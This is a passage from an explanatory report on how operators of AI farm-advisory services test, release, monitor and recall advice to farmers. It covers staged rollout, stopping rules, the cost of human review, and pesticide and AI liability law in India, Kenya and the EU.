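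Researchers can limit how much advice reaches the comparison group by keeping some villages entirely without the service, as both FarmerChat trials are designed to do, although farmers there can still download the app themselves. In the Odisha trial, villages contained farmers from both groups, so the team offered the service to at most 15% of farming households in each local council area. This reduced the flow of advice to the comparison group, but it meant the trial couldn't show what happens when nearly everyone follows the same recommendation.

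To measure whether an advisory service harms farmers who don't use it, researchers can vary the share of households that get the service from village to village, for example none, 15% or 80%, and survey users and non-users in each village. If non-users lose money in the 80% villages, the cause may be an oversupply of onions that lowered prices, or a pest that has become resistant to pesticide. Markets and insects cross village borders, so the trial may need to vary the share across whole market areas.

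The Kenyan trial could now provide some evidence on whether farmers do better or worse when more of their neighbours use the same advisor. An April 2026 amendment to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry divides the 300 villages with the app into three groups of 100. One group gets training sessions that introduce more villagers to FarmerChat, another gets sessions where users share experiences and give Digital Green feedback, and the third gets neither. The evidence would come from comparing the first group with the third, but with about 500 farmers in each group, this comparison could detect only a large difference.

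## Staged release, monitoring and correction

The FarmerChat trials in Kenya and Ethiopia are due to end in 2027 and 2028, but the service already has more than a million users. An operator that doesn't want to wait for a full trial can release advice in stages, extending it to more farmers only as evidence of its safety grows.

Suppose an operator has followed up n farmers and found no serious harm, such as a lost crop. By the same reasoning as for answer tests, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n. If the operator then offers the advice to N new farmers, it might harm up to 3N/n of them. An operator that will accept at most 30 such losses per stage needs:

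N × 3/n ≤ 30

N ≤ 10n

Each stage can therefore be up to ten times as large as the last, for example 300 farmers, then 3,000, then 30,000. Only farmers whose results the operator has checked count towards n, so if the operator serves 3,000 farmers and follows up 500, the next stage can have up to 5,000. The formula also assumes that farmers' results are independent. Farmers in one valley share the same weather and soil map, so each stage should add new areas as well as more people.

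### The five stages

| Stage | What to measure | What should halt expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test: the system answers real questions, but nobody sends the answers | Harmful answers, by crop and topic | A harmful answer whose cause remains unfixed, or a cluster of errors |
| Extension agents check the advice and pass it on | How often agents change it, and why | A dangerous error that the silent test missed |
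| A few dozen randomised villages | Crop damage, spending and illness, compared with villages without the advice | The stopping rule described below, or one poisoning or destroyed field traced to the advice |
| Several growing zones | The same, separately for each zone | Harm in one zone halts that zone, or all of them if they share the cause |
| General release | Random samples of answers and farmers | More harm than in earlier stages |

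The operator should set these limits before each stage begins, because a team that has already paid for the next stage will be tempted to explain away a bad result. A halt gives the team time to find the cause. After a software update, the operator should repeat at least the silent test, since the earlier evidence came from a different version.

### Signs that arrive before the harvest

Harvest results often come too late to guide the next decision, so operators need earlier signs of problems. In Ghana, the major season runs from April to August and the minor season starts in September. By the time researchers have weighed and analysed the August harvest, farmers have planted again.

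Sentinel plots are a small set of fields that staff visit every week. Farmers follow the system's advice on some of these plots and not on others. Satellites can cover far more fields by measuring greenness. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so a common index of greenness is (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

| Sign | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
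|---|---|---|
| Follow-up calls | Farmers blame the advice for hail or drought | Farmers who are polite or don't answer |
| Agents' reports | Several agents report the same dramatic case | Villages that no agent visits |
| Sentinel plots | Goats or a storm damage a few plots | Faults that affect other crops or areas |
| Satellite greenness | Late planting, thin cloud or a well-weeded field | A dead crop under green weeds |

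Satellite data also work poorly for plots as small as those in the Odisha trial. The average plot covered only about 14 squares of 10 m by 10 m, and many of those squares would include part of a neighbour's field.

Most alarms will be false if harm is rare. Suppose advice damages 100 of 10,000 fields, and a satellite check flags 80 of them along with 10% of the healthy fields. Only 7% of the 1,070 alarms are real. If staff then phone the flagged farmers, and the calls are as accurate as the satellite check and their errors are independent of it, 163 alarms remain, which is few enough for agents to visit, and 39% of them are real.

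None of these signs can show whether fertiliser paid for itself. Judging that requires harvest weights and prices, so fertiliser advice can't move through the stages as quickly as herbicide advice.

### A stopping rule for repeated checks

Checking results every week makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary test run once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team repeats it 20 times as data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%.

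A team can decide when to halt expansion by keeping a running score. The team pairs similar villages and tosses a coin to decide which village in each pair gets the advice. Three weeks after the advice goes out, staff count the damaged fields in both villages. The score starts at 1. For each pair, the team multiplies the score by 1.5 if the village with the advice has more damaged fields, multiplies it by 0.5 if that village has fewer, and leaves it unchanged if the two are tied. The team halts expansion if the score reaches 20.

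If the advice makes no difference, the coin toss makes both results equally likely. The average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. A score that averages 1 and can't go below zero has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would push its average above 1. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the team checks the score.

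The rule would trigger a halt if the village with the advice did worse in eight pairs in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). If villages with the advice did worse in three quarters of pairs, the rule would take about 25 pairs on average to trigger a halt, and would do so within 40 pairs more than 80% of the time.

A low score doesn't prove that the advice is safe, and it can delay detection of a new fault. After ten good pairs the score is about 0.001, and it would then take 25 bad pairs in a row to raise it to 20. The team should restart the score at 1 after each major update, although every restart adds a chance of a false alarm.

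### A new armyworm recommendation

*Pezego-HITL*, the study of a pest-advice system for Ghana, includes a sample case of maize in Ejura with three fall armyworm larvae per plant and rain forecast within 24 hours. Suppose an operator there wants to add a recommendation to spray a registered insecticide if more than one plant in five is infested, but to wait if rain could wash it off. The results below are invented.

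The silent test starts in January with 600 questions. Agronomists find six answers that recommend spraying just before rain. All six were for farmers whose phones gave no location, so the advisor had no forecast. The developers make the advisor ask for the nearest town. There are no harmful answers in a test with 600 new questions, so the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.5%.

In April, 30 extension agents start checking the advice before passing it on. They change 60 of the first 600 messages. In 52 cases they only name a product that local shops stock. In the other eight they correct the dose, because the advisor gave an amount per hectare and farmers needed the amount for a knapsack sprayer. Such a mistake could poison someone, so the operator halts the release, adds the conversion and repeats the silent test.

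In September, 20 farmers in one village from each of 40 pairs start receiving the advice directly. The first four pairs all go badly, and the score reaches 5. The team investigates but continues, and the score later falls below 1. At harvest, the farmers who received the advice have earned more, and none of the 800 has lost a crop because of it.

The next stage can therefore include 8,000 farmers across four zones, starting the following April. In one zone, callers hear that larvae are surviving the spray, and sentinel plots confirm it. The operator withdraws the recommendation there and begins general release in the other three zones in September, with the number of farmers still growing at most tenfold at a time. The process has taken 20 months, but would take more than three years with only one growing season a year.

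### Human review in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL* describes a system that looks up registered pesticides in a database and drafts a recommendation. A second AI step checks the product, dose and crop stage, and an extension officer then approves or edits the draft.

Officers reviewed 135 reports from training sessions. They accepted 116 and made substantive changes to 19 (14%), of which 16 involved the choice or dose of pesticide. Many changes only added a local brand name or the amount per knapsack, so 14% is not the rate of dangerous advice. The AI judge flagged 16 of the 19 changed reports and missed three. With so few cases, the share of such reports it misses could be anywhere from 3% to 40%.

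On 1,240 simulated questions, the judge rated 94% of the system's answers as following pesticide rules, compared with 62% for the language model alone. This is a large improvement, but the other 6% is still about 74 answers.

The system reused a previously approved answer for 739 of these questions, apparently without a new review. To reuse an answer, the crop, pest and growth stage must match, and the two cases must also score at least 0.83 on:

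0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × similarity of the described damage

If the location matches perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. Weather isn't part of the score, so a farmer expecting rain could get an answer that an officer approved in a dry week. If an officer misses an error once, many farmers could receive it. An operator could reduce this risk by having officers recheck a random sample of reused answers and by deleting stored answers after each season.

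The user surveys covered all 30 officers equipped for the pilot and 36 farmers. Fourteen officers said they had noticed AI mistakes, and 34 farmers said an officer's check made them trust the advice more. Most farmers thought the app had saved crops, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure harvests. At least 22 of the 36 farmed six acres (2.4 hectares) or more, so they were not typical smallholders.

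### What review costs at scale

The officers in the Ghanaian survey each support about 1,480 farmers on average. If every farmer sent two questions a month, an officer would have about 135 answers to review each working day. At five minutes each, that would take about 11 hours.

BharatVistaar received 7.2 million queries in about five months, or nearly 50,000 a day. Reviewing them all would take about 500 people working eight hours a day. If each reviewer costs $20 a day (an invented figure), a review costs 21 cents, or $5 for the average user's 24 queries. According to the World Bank, combining AI with human advice cuts the cost of extension from around $5 per farmer a year to under $1. Reviewing every answer would therefore cancel the saving.

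Reviewing only the riskiest 5% would take about 25 people and cost 25 cents per user. The share of risky questions may be higher, since pest and disease diagnosis is one of the main uses of FarmerChat, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. If it is 30%, review would cost $1.50 per user. Reviewers could check every answer that names a chemical, plus a random sample of the rest to find risky answers that this rule misses. Human reviewers need to be tested with planted errors as much as AI judges do, because people who see mostly good answers may stop reading carefully.

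### Recalling a wrong recommendation

To recall advice, an operator has to know who received it. For each answer, the operator should record the question, the exact words the farmer heard, the time and place, the software version, and the documents and forecast the system used. If an outdated guideline causes an error, staff can then find everyone who received advice based on it.

Singh and colleagues report that Digital Green records the source of every fact in its AI-generated training data, so staff can recheck the affected facts when a document changes. If a model has already learned from a document that is later deleted, the operator must also block the document's advice or retrain the model, and delete any stored answers that repeat the advice.

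Fast correction matters most for advice that farmers act on quickly. Suppose 10,000 farmers receive a harmful herbicide recommendation, and each day a fifth of those who haven't yet sprayed do so. A correction after one day comes too late for 2,000 of them, rising to about 6,700 if it takes five days.

Some farmers will miss the correction. When PxD piloted weekly voice calls in Nigeria, farmers picked up 74% of them and listened to 84% of the message on average. A correction should therefore start with "do not spray" and go out several times. It should also tell farmers who have already sprayed what to do, such as how long to keep people and animals out of the field. Logs don't include neighbours who heard the advice second-hand, so extension agents and local radio need to repeat the correction.

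Complaints can reveal faults that monitoring misses. A toolkit from the agricultural organisation CABI, *Mitigating risks and maximizing benefits of generative AI in agricultural advisory*, recommends ranking complaints by severity of harm, number of reports and legal implications. Severity should come first, because if bad advice kills a crop, further reports will arrive only after more crops have died.

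Compensation doesn't have to cost much if serious harm is rare. If one farmer in 1,000 loses a crop worth $150 because of the advice, a fund would need 15 cents per farmer, plus the cost of checking claims. But a single error that reached many farmers could empty the fund, so the operator would need insurance or a government guarantee.

### What operators do and publish

The World Bank says that in most current deployments, experts review the AI's advice before it reaches farmers. That description fits PaddyAI, which drafts messages for PxD's agronomists, better than FarmerChat, which Digital Green describes as giving advice in real time.

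Digital Green's experts mostly work before and after farmers' conversations with FarmerChat. Singh and colleagues report that reviewers have checked over 25,000 question-answer pairs from four countries. Even if farmers had received all of these answers, they would make up about 0.3% of the 8 million that FarmerChat had given by June 2026. Rural Voice reports that local agronomists and vets regularly check answers farmers have received and feed corrections back into the models. This can stop an error from reaching more farmers but can't protect those who received it before it was corrected. The International Food Policy Research Institute is testing FarmerChat with users in India and Kenya from 2025 to 2027 and reviewing its agronomic accuracy. Rural 21 says the official results will follow once the analysis is complete.

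PxD publishes more about its experiments than most operators. Its public registry covers over 80 trials. In 13 of the 15 that had a comparison group without digital advice, PxD found clear positive effects on knowledge, adoption or productivity. PxD also planned to expand its Nigerian service in stages, from about 10,000 farmers in the pilot to 100,000 or more in the next rainy season. The early results it published cover how many farmers answered and listened, but they don't show whether the advice was right.

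India's government has trained call-centre staff to survey farmers about its monsoon forecasts and now uses the Kisan Call Center hotline to collect feedback on its digital services. According to PxD, BharatVistaar had rapid user testing before its launch. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government policy body NITI Aayog, says the platform has connected more than 140 million farmers. That figure is over 400 times the number who had asked the platform a question by July, so it does not show how many have tested the advice.

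None of these operators seems to have published a rule for which results would make it halt expansion. Publishing one would take almost no effort, and outsiders could then check whether the operator followed it.

### Legal duties in India, Kenya and the EU

India's Insecticides Act of 1968 requires pesticides to be registered and sellers to be licensed. A draft Pesticides Management Bill would replace the Act and toughen penalties (Athrady, *Government invites public comments on Draft Pesticides Management Bill, 2025*). In September 2026, the agriculture minister was still consulting on new legislation (Webindia123, *Clear need for new legislation concerning seeds, pesticides*, 2026).

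The draft seems to leave a gap in the regulation of advice. *Pesticide Management Bill, 2025 falls short of addressing risks to farmers* (2026), an opinion article in The South First, criticises the draft for not licensing agricultural advisers. The industry group CropLife India wants online platforms to follow the same rules as ordinary pesticide markets (Business Standard's *Pesticide industry seeks tighter rules for online sales and traceability* (2026)). Those rules might still not cover a chatbot that recommends a product without selling it. The campaign site Kisan Swaraj wants the new law to keep a compensation fund from the 2020 draft. According to The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture*, it remains unclear who would be accountable if farmers lost money after following BharatVistaar's advice.

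Kenya also requires pesticides to be registered, and its proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill could regulate the advisor itself. Operators of high-risk AI would need state approval, and those without it could face fines of up to 5 million shillings ($38,000) or up to three years in jail (TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026)). The bill had its first reading in the Senate in April 2026 and is at the second reading stage, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026).

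Summaries of Kenya's AI bill differ on whether farm advice would count as high-risk. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* lists agriculture among the high-risk sectors, while Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) does not. Chambers says that operators of high-risk systems would have to assess risks before release and keep records of inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years. Those records would make recalls much easier. But Techweez (2026) objects that the bill also requires audit trails for training data, which local developers can't supply for models that others built.

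EU countries must provide training and certification for professional pesticide advisers, but those rules were written for human advisers. The EU's AI Act doesn't list farm advice among its high-risk uses, although it generally requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, including free ones supplied as part of a commercial activity. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a small-print notice like the one the sesame farmer in Chuzhou overlooked would not be a sufficient defence.

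The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains how this might apply to chatbots, although EU courts have yet to settle the question. In one of its examples, a platform shows a user someone else's skin remedy, which says to apply a poultice for eight hours instead of eight minutes. The platform isn't liable for simply displaying the remedy, but it can be liable if its AI composes the same faulty recipe from several sources. A chatbot that composes a spraying plan from web pages seems closer to the second case.

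A farmer poisoned by a wrong dose could therefore have a claim, but one who only lost a crop usually would not. The directive covers neither property used only for professional purposes nor purely financial losses such as money wasted on fertiliser. A family that grows maize partly to eat might be able to argue that its field isn't purely professional. The claimant must normally prove that the advice was defective and caused the damage, which is harder when a person chose to act on it. But a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so, which gives companies a strong reason to keep good logs.

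### When delay costs more than it saves

Supporters of early deployment can object that 20 months of testing deprives farmers of real gains. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the type of advice. Let p be the chance that a recommendation has an undiscovered fault affecting everyone, G the gain per farmer if it is sound, and L the loss if it is faulty. If a season of small-scale testing would reveal the fault, releasing the advice to everyone now is better than waiting when:

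p < G / (G + L)

This is the rule for when an AI advisor should decline to answer, applied to a whole recommendation.

| Advice (invented figures) | Gain if sound | Loss if faulty | Release now if the chance of a fault is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing between bean plants | $5 | $10 | 33% |
| Amount of fertiliser | $20 | $60 | 25% |
| Choice of herbicide | $10 | $240 | 4% |

An operator could estimate p, the chance that a recommendation has a serious fault, from its own record. If one in 20 of its past recommendations had such a fault, p is about 5%. At that level, the operator could release the spacing advice after the silent test, but should take the herbicide advice through every stage. The thresholds should be lower for poor farmers, who are less able to absorb a loss. Waiting for a test is worth less if the test might miss the fault.

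The operator can often release part of the advice early. In the armyworm example, the advisor could first help farmers identify the pest, count infested plants and contact an officer, while leaving out the insecticide and dose. Withholding that information could also harm farmers, because they may rely on local shops instead; 24 of the 36 Ghanaian farmers had previously bought sprays from one without advice. If shops recommend the wrong product more often than the unfinished advisor does, the operator should release the full advice sooner. The operator could compare the two before the season starts, using simulated customers.
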